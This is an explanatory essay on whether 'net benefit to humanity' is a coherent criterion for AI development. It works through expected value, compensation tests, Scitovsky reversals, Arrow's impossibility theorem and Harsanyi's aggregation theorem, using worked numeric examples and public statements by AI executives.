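# Is aggregate net benefit to humanity a coherent criterion for decisions about AI development?

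## What does it mean to say that AI is a net benefit to humanity?

The net benefit of a choice is its total gains minus its total losses, measured against a baseline, which is the course of events the choice is compared with. Economists apply the idea to dams, medicines and safety rules. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), people usually use it more loosely, to claim that the technology will do humanity more good than harm. They offer this claim as a reason to build or release more capable systems, or to regulate them lightly.

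Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told Politico in October 2026 that people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He said he would therefore not give up its gains for a promise of no major hacks, no misuse and no scams (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*). Three weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown, and President Donald Trump had answered that AI would bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*). Google's *AI Principles* make this comparison company policy by committing Google to models and applications whose "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

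Trump is talking about the technology as a whole, Altman about what people will do with it under light regulation, and Google about particular models and applications. The difference matters because net benefit is a property of choices, and AI as a whole is not a choice. Suppose ten releases bring gains of 10 units each and an eleventh does 30 units of damage. The eleventh release was a mistake, even though AI as a whole produced a net benefit of 70 units.

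### The claim as a formula

Aggregation means combining the gains and losses of many individuals into one overall judgment, and the simplest way to do it is to add them up. Nobody knows in advance what a new system will do, so the addition has to cover several possible outcomes. The usual tool for that is expected value: the value of each possible outcome times its probability, summed. Together they give

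$$NB(A) = \sum_{s} p_s \sum_{i} w_i \, g_i(s)$$

Here *A* is the choice, *s* runs over its possible outcomes and *p* is the probability of each. Within an outcome, *i* runs over individuals, *g* is each individual's gain compared with the baseline (negative for a loss), and *w* is the weight on that gain or loss. Calling *A* a net benefit means that the total is above zero.

A release with a 90 percent chance of adding 100 units of welfare overall and a 10 percent chance of destroying 500 has an expected value of 90 minus 50, or +40. If the chance of the bad outcome is really 20 percent, the expected value is 80 minus 100, or −20, so a ten-point error in the probability is enough to turn an expected net benefit into an expected net harm.

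The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) use this kind of reasoning on a much larger scale. They compare the aggregate welfare of futures ranging from an economy of abundance to human extinction after a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with ours. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety, though they concede that the probabilities are highly uncertain. So weighing good against bad does not automatically favour going ahead. The result depends on what the speaker assumes about six things: who counts, what counts as welfare, the weights, the probabilities, the period and the baseline.

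"Humanity" leaves open whether people not yet born count. It also excludes every nonhuman being, which may one day decide whether AI counts as a net benefit. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers guest commentary hostile to utilitarianism, supposes that AI systems turn out to be sentient, can each feel far more pleasure than a person, and can vastly outnumber us. The total benefit to all sentient beings would then be highest if AIs received nearly all resources, even if that deprived humans of them. If only humans counted, the same future would be a disaster. The commentary treats this as a reason to reject the utilitarian sum, but a utilitarian would reply that leaving sentient beings out of the count also needs a reason.

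Welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it. Philosophers commonly divide accounts of it into those based on pleasure and suffering, those based on getting what one wants, and those based on a list of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship. Consider a lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening, enjoys it, and stops seeing his friends. He is better off on the first two accounts, but perhaps worse off on the third. Altman defends accepting some harm for the sake of the technology's benefits "and people having the agency", but it is unclear whether agency is one of those benefits or a separate good left out of the sum. "More good stuff than bad stuff", another of his phrases, could even mean that good deeds outnumber bad ones, although a thousand useful answers do not obviously outweigh one engineered epidemic.

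Weighting everyone equally is a choice, though an easy one to overlook because it feels like using no weights. One alternative is to give more weight to a dollar that reaches a poorer person. *Suicidal Compassion* favours another, Eigenism, which holds that each individual's care for someone else should depend on how closely the two are connected. That may describe ordinary morality quite well. But my weights would then differ from a stranger's, so there would be no single figure for the net benefit to humanity.

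The period matters when losses come early and gains come late. If a system puts people out of work in its first three years and helps to produce new medicines in its fifteenth, the total can be negative over five years and positive over thirty. The baseline also matters, because a release can look good compared with a world without AI and poor compared with the same release six months later with better safeguards.

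A defender of the public claim can fairly answer that people can call vaccines a good thing without first filling in the six blanks. A loose claim is still plainly true if the total is positive under every reasonable way of filling them. Read charitably, "orders of magnitude" is a claim of this sort, because if gains exceed losses a hundredfold, doubling the weight on the losers still leaves a net benefit. Only a blank whose contents can vary by a factor of a hundred could overturn that margin, and the probability of a disaster that kills billions is an obvious candidate. Altman treats that risk separately. Sunil reports that Altman does not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control to AI, and that he called a 10 percent risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade unacceptable. His words are consistent with two very different positions, that the total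 turns negative at that point or that no total could justify the gamble.

### Three senses of "coherent"

The question "Is net benefit a coherent criterion?" could mean three things. The first is whether the claim that AI is a net benefit is definite, meaning some fact makes it true or false. The second is whether the criterion is consistent, meaning it ranks options without contradiction. If it ranks A above B and B above C, for example, it must rank A above C. The third is whether the criterion is usable, meaning decision-makers can find the inputs accurately and soon enough to reach an answer.

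A claim can be definite without being usable. The number of fish in the sea on 1 January 1900 was either odd or even, but nobody will ever know which. Consistency is a separate matter. With all six blanks fixed, the formula gives every option a single number against the same baseline, so the resulting ranking can't be circular. People who fill the blanks differently for each comparison can end up with circular preferences. For example, a committee might prefer immediate release to staged release because consumers gain sooner, staged release to a year's delay because it eliminates fewer jobs, and the delay to immediate release because it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Each comparison may be right by its own measure, but together they leave the committee with no best option, because for every option it prefers another.

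A criterion can be coherent and still be wrong. For example, a rule to maximise the income of people born on a Tuesday is definite, consistent and fairly usable, but no one should follow it.

If net benefit turns out not to be usable, how much that matters depends on whether it is meant as a standard or a decision procedure. A standard is an account of what makes a choice right, while a decision procedure is a method for making the choice. Utilitarian philosophers have separated the two since the nineteenth century. Outside ethics, an investor whose standard is the highest return may do better by buying an index fund than by trying to estimate the return on every share. Similarly, a developer could hold that the best release policy is the one with the greatest net benefit and still decide by fixed safety tests, because its own estimates of net benefit are too easy to skew.

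Cullen O'Keefe (2020), who wrote a series of posts on "AI benefits" while working at OpenAI, makes a related distinction in the discussion under *AI Benefits Post 2*. He likes the idea of maximising quality-adjusted life years, a measure from health economics that counts a year of life for less if it is lived in poor health. But he thinks it would be bad if one very powerful AI benefactor unilaterally imposed that aim on the world. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, raised a similar objection more bluntly after Altman's interview, complaining that "a handful of tech oligarchs" would be deciding about safety for everyone else. Someone could accept every figure in Altman's calculation and still agree with DeSantis about who should act on it.

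Treating net benefit as a standard rather than a decision procedure protects it from the objection that nobody can calculate it. But a company that defends it this way, and admits that it cannot work out the total, cannot also claim that its latest model meets the standard. Google's wording, with its "likely" benefits and "foreseeable" risks, refers to what a company can know when it decides, so it reads as a decision procedure and has to be usable to mean much.

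### Net benefit, benefit to everyone, and wide benefit

Public statements slide between three claims: that the gains from AI exceed the losses, that AI benefits everyone, and that its benefits spread widely.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) separates the first two formally. It considers several types of people who all use the same algorithm for a task. It calculates total welfare by multiplying each type's expected utility (welfare expressed as a number) by the probability of that type and adding the results. Its stricter measure, "uplift", requires every type to do better in expectation with the algorithm than by doing the task alone. Uplift guarantees that the total rises, because every type gains, but the total can also rise without uplift if a large gain for one type outweighs a loss for another.

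In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that every person has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, and that the mere opportunity to benefit does not satisfy this claim. They offer this as a standard for judging institutions and leave open which mechanisms would meet it. One of their historical cases shows why they don't consider a positive total enough. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Compared with a world without forceps, the secret instrument presumably produced a net benefit, since it helped some mothers and left those the family never treated no worse off. But after the surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar design in 1723, forceps became standard practice within a decade.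 The secrecy had allowed all the deaths that earlier publication could have prevented.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also treat the claim to benefit as separate from any right to a say in governing the technology. The two can conflict. One view is that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains. Everybody might then benefit while almost nobody had control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that Altman called that proposal "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

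The best-known statement of wide benefit is the shared benefit principle, one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." Taken literally, the principle considers only how many people benefit. It sets no minimum size for the benefit and no limit on what the remaining people may lose. *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collects reactions to the principle. The AI researcher Susan Craw agreed with it, but only for AI technologies taken together, so a single system need not benefit many people. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that it assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, which might permit severe harm to a small group for the sake of greater happiness overall.

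Lin's worry applies to the plain sum, and even more strongly to a headcount. A sum reflects how badly the small group suffers, while a headcount treats a ruined life and a trivial inconvenience alike as one person who did not benefit. In the principle's defence, it is one of 23, and its supporters need not treat it as the only test. Lin also grants that weighing pros and cons often makes sense.

O'Keefe's account mixes all of these. In *AI Benefits Post 2*, the main goal is to maximise wellbeing. The four secondary goals are a fair and broad distribution, respect for the autonomy of those who benefit, democratic decision-making where possible, and modesty about predicting the effects of one's plans. The wellbeing and distribution goals partly overlap, since extra income probably adds less to wellbeing the more one already has. O'Keefe says he has not come close to solving how to trade the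 goals off when they conflict. Without some rule for doing so, the five goals do not yield a ranking.

He also separates beneficial AI from aligned AI. Using Gabriel's classification, he notes that "aligned" can mean that a system follows a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences or informed preferences, or serves that person's interests, and that a system can do any of these while harming everybody else. Only a system that does what it morally ought to is beneficial by definition. A laboratory that had made its model perfectly obedient would therefore still have to determine whether the model was a net benefit to humanity.

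### A hundred people

A small example makes the differences concrete. An AI system affects the incomes of 100 people, in dollars over one year, as follows.

| People | Income without the system | Change for each | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200,000 | +50,000 | +500,000 |
| 30 | 40,000 | −10,000 | −300,000 |
| 60 | 40,000 | +1,000 | +60,000 |
| All 100 | | | +260,000 |

The example fills each blank in the simplest way: only these hundred people count, money stands in for welfare, all weights are equal, the outcome is certain, the period is one year, and the baseline is what each person would have earned without the system. On these terms, the system has a net benefit of 260,000 dollars. It does not benefit everyone, because thirty people lose a quarter of their income. Whether its benefits spread widely depends on the measure: seventy of the hundred people gain something,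 but ten of them receive about 89 percent of all the gains. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), a paper on economics after AI reaches general human-level abilities, warns that a single aggregate "can conceal who gains, who loses", as the figure of 260,000 dollars does on its own. The later sections examine whether that figure is still enough to settle the matter.

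## Can the gains of the winners make up for the losses of the losers?

The system in the example of the hundred people is not a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, because thirty people lose 10,000 dollars each. Hardly any large changes are Pareto improvements, so an economist who may recommend only those can recommend almost nothing. Hicks (1939) explained why they are so rare in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*: economic reforms shift prices, and any shift helps people on one side of the market and hurts people on the other. If AI makes translation cheap, for example, publishers gain and translators lose.

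In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no one can compare different people's satisfactions scientifically, so economists should not try. HET Website's *The Paretian System* recounts Roy Harrod's reply that, on this view, economists could not even defend the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, because landowners lost by it. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the compensation test to get around this problem. Under the test, a change is an improvement if the winners could pay the losers enough to make up for their losses and still gain. This avoids comparing satisfactions because each loser's own preferences determine how much is enough. The test does not require the winners to pay, and Kaldor called whether the landowners should receive compensation "a political question".

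In the running example, the winners gain 560,000 dollars and the losers lose 300,000. The winners could fully compensate the losers and keep 260,000, so the system passes the test even if the winners pay nothing.

In *Pareto's Revenge*, Kanbur (2005) finds the reasoning hard to follow. If the winners do compensate the losers, the change is a Pareto improvement and the test was unnecessary. If they don't, he sees no ground for calling the change an improvement except a value judgment that gains and losses can be added without weights, which is the comparison between people that the test was supposed to avoid. The economist Ian Little had already made this point in 1950 with the example of a change that harms the poor and enriches the rich so much that the rich could more than compensate them, but would not.

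The best defence of the test is that it shows only what is economically possible and leaves politicians to decide whether to make the change and whether to compensate anyone. On this reading, the 260,000 dollars means that there is enough money to pay the losers. It does not establish that releasing the system would be good, which a company must show if it offers net benefit as its justification.

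Even on the modest reading, the cost of paying compensation matters. Hicks pointed out that nearly any form of compensation, such as a change in taxes, will affect production, and he thought this would often be reason enough to reject reforms with small gains. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, likewise warn that the cost of compensation can be large. The winners in the example could spend up to $1.87 for every dollar that reached the losers before using up their gains. Had they gained only $330,000, a cost of more than ten cents on the dollar would have left them unable to compensate the losers in full without ending up worse off themselves.

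### Two states that each beat the other

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can contradict itself. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a simple example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in which Ann and Bob each prefer one unit each of two goods, *g* and *h*, to two units of either.

| | Ann has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
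| State S | 2 of *g* | 1 of *h* |
| State T | 1 of *g* | 2 of *h* |

Suppose Ann and Bob move from S to T. Bob gains and Ann loses, but Bob could give Ann one *h*. She would then have one of each good, which she prefers to the two *g* she had in S, and he would have one *h*, as he did in S. If the goods can be divided, he could give her slightly less than one *h*, and both would be better off than in S. So T passes the test against S.

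Now suppose they start in T and consider moving to S. Ann would gain and Bob would lose. But Ann could give Bob one *g*. She would then have one *g*, as in T, and he would have one of each, which he prefers to two *h*. So S also passes the test against T. Anyone who followed the test would move from S to T and then back to S.

Scitovsky proposed a double test, under which a new state is better only if it passes the compensation test against the old one and the old one fails that test against it. This removes the contradiction by leaving S and T unranked, but it does not remove every inconsistency. *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* (Gorman, 1955) showed that each change in a series can pass the double test even though the overall change does not. The table below gives a small example. A higher number means that a person prefers that position, but Ann's numbers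 cannot be compared with Bob's.

| Option | Ann and Bob as things stand | What redistribution could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 and 1 | nothing else |
| Y | 2 and 3 | 7 and 2 |
| Z | 3 and 4 | nothing else |

Y beats X, because redistribution within Y could put both people above their positions in X, while redistribution within X could not put both above their positions in Y. Z beats Y, because both people are better off in Z, and no redistribution within Y would put both above their positions in Z. Yet Z does not beat X, because Ann has fallen from 6 to 3 and no redistribution within Z could bring her back to 6. A developer that compared each new model only with the previous one could likewise pass the double test at every step, even though the last model would fail it when compared with the first.

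Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter rule in 1950. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if, for every possible distribution of the second option's goods, some distribution of the first option's goods would make everyone better off. The rule is consistent, but few real choices satisfy it.

Just and colleagues think that critics have made far too much of reversals. If *g* is wheat and *h* is cotton in Coleman's example, and an acre of land can grow either, then Ann, who has two units of wheat in S, would do better to plant half her land with cotton. Once Ann in S and Bob in T have made such obvious improvements, neither state passes the test against the other. Reversals also disappear if the winners actually compensate the losers. And when a new technology changes what an economy can produce, a reversal can occur only if the economy can now make more of some things but less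 of others. New technology normally adds possibilities without removing any.

This is a good reply for much software, since people who dislike a writing assistant can go on writing without one. It is weaker where AI removes something people used to have. Before convincing voice cloning, a parent could take a daughter's voice on the phone as proof of who was calling. No individual can now restore that assurance by declining to use the technology. If AI supplies more of some goods while destroying others, the condition that Just and colleagues treat as unusual may hold.

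### What people would pay

Analysts usually estimate how much money each winner would give up to have the change and how much each loser would need to accept it, then subtract the second total from the first. They seldom work out who could give which goods to whom. In 1974 Robin Boadway showed that this difference can be positive even when the winners cannot compensate the losers. Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, conclude that where direct transfers are feasible, a positive difference is necessary but not sufficient for compensation to be possible.

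The trouble comes from changing prices. Suppose Ann and Bob share a fixed stock of goods, divided so that neither can gain unless the other loses. A policy shifts some goods from Bob to Ann, which changes prices. At the new prices, Ann's goods are worth 130 dollars and Bob's are worth 70. Their old shares would cost 100 dollars each at these prices, but each could switch towards whatever has become cheaper, so Ann could be as satisfied as before with 95 dollars and Bob with 97. Ann would therefore pay up to 35 dollars for the change, while Bob would need 27 to accept it.

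The sum is +8, yet there are no more goods than before and the original division was already efficient, so Ann cannot compensate Bob and still gain. If she tried, their spending would shift, prices would change again, and the 95 and 97 dollars would no longer be enough. The same reasoning usually gives a positive sum for moving back to the original division too. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, this makes the sum a less consistent test than the one Kaldor and Hicks proposed.

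What people would pay also depends on what they have. Imagine a translator who would need 15,000 dollars a year to give up her profession willingly, but could afford to pay at most 8,000 a year to keep it. Automating her work is worth 10,000 a year to her clients. If they must compensate her, the automation doesn't go ahead, because 10,000 is less than 15,000. If she must pay them to hold off, it does, because 8,000 is less than 10,000. The outcome therefore depends on who has the right to decide at the start. Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem*, makes the broader point that the set of efficient outcomes generally shifts whenever the distribution of income does. An analyst therefore cannot identify the one efficient use of AI before settling who gets what.

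### Why transformative AI is harder than a bridge

These problems matter little for a project like a bridge. Adding up money gains is consistent if relative prices stay the same, which cost-benefit studies ordinarily assume. A new bridge may raise house prices at either end, but it barely changes what a nurse earns or what bread costs in the rest of the country. Transformative AI, by definition, changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It would change the price of labour, and with it most people's incomes and the prices of most things they buy.

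If AI supplies a million extra hours of legal advice and the price falls from 300 dollars an hour to 3, those hours are worth 300 million dollars at the old price and 3 million at the new one. The old price overstates their value because many of the new clients would never have paid 300 dollars, and the new price understates it because some would have paid nearly that much. The true value lies somewhere in between, and to find it an analyst needs to know how many hours people would buy at prices that nobody has yet seen.

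Large changes in income cause a separate error, even if prices stay put. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, examine projects big enough to shift a whole economy's growth. The usual method values every extra dollar at the rate that applied before the project. If people get less from each extra dollar as they grow richer, that overstates a large gain. Under a common assumption, that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, the size of the error is

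$$\frac{\Delta}{c} - \ln\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{c}\right)$$

where *c* is consumption without the project and *Δ* is the gain. A gain of 10 percent counts as 0.100 by the usual method, but its true value is about 0.095, so the method overstates it by roughly 5 percent. On the same assumption, the method would overstate a doubling of consumption by 44 percent and understate the loss of half one's consumption by 28 percent.

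Gollier (2011), in *Discounting and risk adjusting non-marginal investment projects*, raises the same worry about climate projects and infrastructure in developing countries. Economists can still evaluate large changes by modelling the economy with and without the project and directly comparing welfare in the two, as some studies of climate policy do. But the comparison can be no more accurate than the forecast of what the economy would look like after transformative AI.

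### Do the losses even out?

In 1941 Hicks published another defence of leaving compensation unpaid. He argued that if a society adopts every change that passes the test, today's losers will gain from some later change, and in the long run nearly everyone will be better off. Little answered that nothing guarantees the later gain.

Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, tested this idea in a simulation. Each simulated society adopts up to 100 public projects, all with benefits greater than their costs. A lottery decides who benefits from each project, and everyone pays in line with the American income tax. After about 20 projects, roughly 90 percent of people are ahead overall. The lasting losers in this model are mostly the rich, largely because the highest-earning tenth pay about 70 percent of the costs.

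However, the argument depends mostly on the lottery, which gives someone who loses in one round as good a chance as anyone else in the next. Zerbe and Scott acknowledge that real policies do not distribute gains and losses at random. The losses from AI seem especially unlikely to be random. A copywriter who loses work to one model is more likely than a plumber to lose work to its successor, because both models do the same kind of work.

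Trade is a closer test of the defence than a lottery, since economists have long recommended opening markets because the total gains exceed the losses. In 2013 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson reported that the surge of Chinese imports into the United States had lowered wages and raised unemployment in the places whose factories competed with those imports. They later found that employment and incomes there were still depressed in 2019, although the surge had levelled off around 2010. This does not show that trade with China was a net loss for Americans, but it does show that a worker could wait a decade without seeing the losses even out. Kanbur remarks that a worker who has lost a job to trade gets "cold comfort" from the promise of another in five years.

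Governments have sometimes tried to make hypothetical compensation real. Since 1962 the United States has run a programme of retraining and income support for workers displaced by imports, but Congress let its authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022, even though imports continued. Kanbur quotes the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati, a firm supporter of free trade, who told Congress that poor countries opening their markets have no such programmes because they "do not have the funds".

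### Who loses from AI, and who would pay them?

Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, expects AI to redistribute the benefits of production among workers, firms, industries and nations. Early measurements suggest the losers may be quite a specific group. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in the same year that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in eleven exposed occupations.

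The two results can both be right, because an average over everyone in an occupation can stay flat while employers hire fewer beginners. A young person who never gets a first job is not counted as someone whose pay fell, and a compensation scheme for people who lose their jobs would miss them too. Both studies also describe systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so neither is a good guide to the size of future losses.

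Some would say that society owes the losers nothing, since everybody knows that inventions can destroy jobs and workers should allow for the risk. Hicks thought this argument was probably decisive for ordinary inventions, though he also warned that refusing compensation in every case would weaken support for efficient policies in general. The argument depends on people being able to foresee the risk and protect themselves against it, and someone who became a translator in 1995 could hardly have done either.

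Kanbur prefers a standing guarantee to a separate fund for every shock. Taxes on people above an agreed minimum income would raise everyone else to that minimum, whatever had caused their losses. Governments would not need to prove that AI, rather than trade or a recession, had caused someone to lose a job, and young people who never found one would qualify too. But the guarantee would not help losers who stay above the minimum. In the running example, the thirty losers fall from 40,000 to 30,000 dollars a year, so they would receive nothing if the minimum were 25,000. Kanbur accepts that losers above the minimum may need separate compensation, if only to stop them from blocking the change.

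A national guarantee also needs winners whom the government can tax. If a model run from California replaces call-centre workers in Manila, most of the gains may go to shareholders and customers outside the Philippines. The change could easily pass the compensation test worldwide even though the Philippine government cannot tax most of the gains.

The windfall clause, which O'Keefe and several colleagues set out in 2020, is one proposal for moving money across national borders. An AI company would promise to give away part of any future profits so large relative to world output that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The promise costs little today, because the company will probably never earn that much. If it does, the money could go to people in countries without AI companies of their own.

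The clause is an incomplete form of compensation, though. Workers may lose their jobs years before any company reaches the threshold. If competition keeps AI cheap, no company may ever reach it, because the gains will go to customers instead. And money spent for the benefit of humanity need not go to the people who lost. Suppose, in the running example, that the top ten's 500,000 dollars were a company's profit, and that the clause took 20 percent of everything above 100,000 dollars, raising 80,000 dollars. If all of that went to the thirty losers, it would cover 27 percent of their losses. If it were divided equally among all hundred people, each would get 800 dollars, and each loser would still be 9,200 dollars worse off.

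Full compensation can also shrink the total gain, though not everyone sees that as an objection. Kanbur imagines a reform that gives one poor person 100 and takes 30 from another who is equally poor, for a total gain of 70. At a cost of 10, the government could redesign the reform so that each person gains 30, for a total of 60. Kanbur prefers the redesigned version because he is unwilling to let one poor person's gain cancel another's loss. Maximizing unweighted net benefit would require choosing the original.

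## Can the welfare of different people be added up?

The 260,000 dollars in the running example is a sum of money. A sum of welfare would account for an extra dollar being worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, but it requires comparisons of welfare between people, which Robbins thought unscientific. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, without such comparisons, no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking can meet a few conditions that seem reasonable.

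Suppose three countries vote on how to share 100 billion dollars a year in taxes on AI companies, and each cares only about its own share.

| Plan | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Countries 2 and 3 prefer B to A, countries 1 and 3 prefer C to B, and countries 1 and 2 prefer A to C. Whatever plan they adopt, a majority wants to replace it. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), that majority rule is especially prone to them when people are dividing something and each wants a bigger share.

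Arrow considered every possible rule that takes in people's rankings of the options and produces a ranking for society. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he wanted the rule to meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
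- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become society's.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting can produce a cycle. Giving each option points for its place on each voter's list avoids cycles, but a change in people's opinion of C can reverse society's ranking of A and B.

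Rankings show that Ann prefers A and Bob prefers B, but not whether Ann's life is at stake or only her convenience. Arrow deliberately used only rankings because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Sen traced Arrow's impossibility result to this restriction. When rules may also use comparisons between people, even rough ones about who is worse off than whom, some satisfy all of Arrow's other requirements.

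Measuring each person's welfare more precisely doesn't help without a common unit. Suppose a release raises Ann's welfare by 2 units on her own scale and lowers Bob's by 3 on his, for a total of −1. Nothing fixes the size of Ann's unit relative to Bob's, so an analyst could equally well multiply all Ann's numbers by ten, making the total +17.

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, notes that most specialists now see a second way out, which is to drop the condition about third options. For example, an analyst could score everyone's worst available option as 0 and their best as 1, then add the scores. Baccelli argues that this also involves comparisons between people. The example supports this, because the scoring treats the difference between best and worst as equally important for everyone, even if one person could lose a job and another a discount.

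### Does Arrow's theorem leave humanity without a common objective?

Sornette, Lera and Wu write in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) that humanity "lacks a coherent, self-consistent objective function", and cite Arrow's theorem as the formal statement of the problem. In their view, no definition of society's best interest can be fair, consistent and non-dictatorial all at once. If they are right, net benefit to humanity would not be a consistent criterion.

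Arrow's theorem doesn't establish this. Adding up everyone's welfare gives a ranking that has no cycles, respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and compares any two options without reference to a third. It requires the comparisons between people that Arrow excluded, but Sornette and colleagues rely on such comparisons too. They accept that aggregate human welfare has risen over time, though unevenly, and nobody can know that without weighing some people's gains against other people's losses.

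They also cite wars, colonial rule and environmental destruction, which show that humanity does not act as a single agent with a single aim. But this doesn't rule out some outcomes being better for humanity overall. A family can quarrel about money for years even though some budgets would clearly leave its members better off overall than others.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) cites Arrow more cautiously, for the difficulty of building a social ranking that meets several reasonable democratic conditions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) even supplies common objectives, deriving ways to train AI systems to maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any individual or group. It tests these methods on real human preferences about matters such as kidney allocation and food distribution. The methods assume that each person's utility is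 a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, and adding these utilities together assumes that they share a common unit.

A better argument for the sceptical conclusion is that people disagree about the comparisons themselves. Sen mentions that if comparisons of welfare are only opinions, society has to combine those opinions, which looks like a new problem of social choice. Arrow's difficulty could then return when society combines them. In practice, somebody usually settles the disagreement without announcing it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) describes how this happens when developers train a model on the judgments of people who disagree. The training merges those judgments into one collective preference, which fixes the trade-offs between values and obscures how they were fixed.

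### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Even if people's welfare can be compared, addition may not be the right way to use the comparisons. The economist John Harsanyi argued for addition in 1955, based on how people evaluate risks.

Expected utility theory assigns numbers to outcomes by comparing them with gambles. Suppose Ann's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and her best has a utility of 1. If keeping her present job is exactly as good for her as a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the job has a utility of 0.7. Harsanyi assumed that both individual and social evaluations follow this theory. He also assumed that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it is better for society. This is the Pareto principle applied to risks. He proved that, for a fixed population, these assumptions make social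 utility a weighted sum of individual utilities.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) derives the result for two people. Let *S(a, b)* be the social utility of an outcome that has utility *a* for Ann and *b* for Bob, with *S(0, 0)* = 0. The derivation compares two tosses of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | Ann gets *a*, Bob gets *b* | both get 0 |
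| Toss 2 | Ann gets *a*, Bob gets 0 | Ann gets 0, Bob gets *b* |

Ann has an even chance of *a* in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of *b* in both. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good for society. Society values a gamble at its expected utility, which means that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}S(a,b) + \tfrac{1}{2}S(0,0) = \tfrac{1}{2}S(a,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}S(0,b)$$

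and therefore *S(a, b) = S(a, 0) + S(0, b)*. The contributions of Ann and Bob simply add.

The remaining step is to find *S(a, 0)*. By the definition of utility, getting *a* for certain is as good for Ann as a probability *a* of her best outcome. Bob stays at 0 either way, so society must be indifferent too, and *S(a, 0)* equals *a* times *S(1, 0)*. Call *S(1, 0)* Ann's weight, and do the same for Bob:

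$$S(a,b) = w_{\text{Ann}}\,a + w_{\text{Bob}}\,b$$

The argument depends largely on how the two tosses are compared. Someone who cares about equality may well prefer the first, in which Ann and Bob do well or badly together, to the second, which is certain to leave one worse off than the other. The Pareto principle rules out that preference because the first toss is no better for either of them. The theorem also requires people to agree on the probabilities, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain.

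Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the theorem leaves no room for fairness. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two equally ill patients, Ann and Bob. It can give the kidney to Ann or toss a coin. If the two have equal weights and equal amounts to gain, the weighted sum is the same either way, because one patient lives and one dies. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance. This view required him to reject one of the axioms of expected utility theory for society's evaluations, though he could keep it for individuals.

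Harsanyi would not make that exception. In a 1975 paper, he argued that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality", by which he meant the axioms. The philosopher John Broome gave a more conciliatory answer. He argued that if the hospital ignores Bob, Bob is treated unfairly as well as missing out on the kidney, and the unfairness itself harms him. Once the hospital counts that harm among Bob's losses, the coin toss has the higher total, and choosing it is consistent with the axioms. But the analyst must then know how each outcome came about, because a record of who lived and who died would be the same whether or not anyone tossed a coin.

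### Is it welfare that gets added?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities describe how good various gambles are for a person, which may differ from the welfare that utilitarians want to add up.

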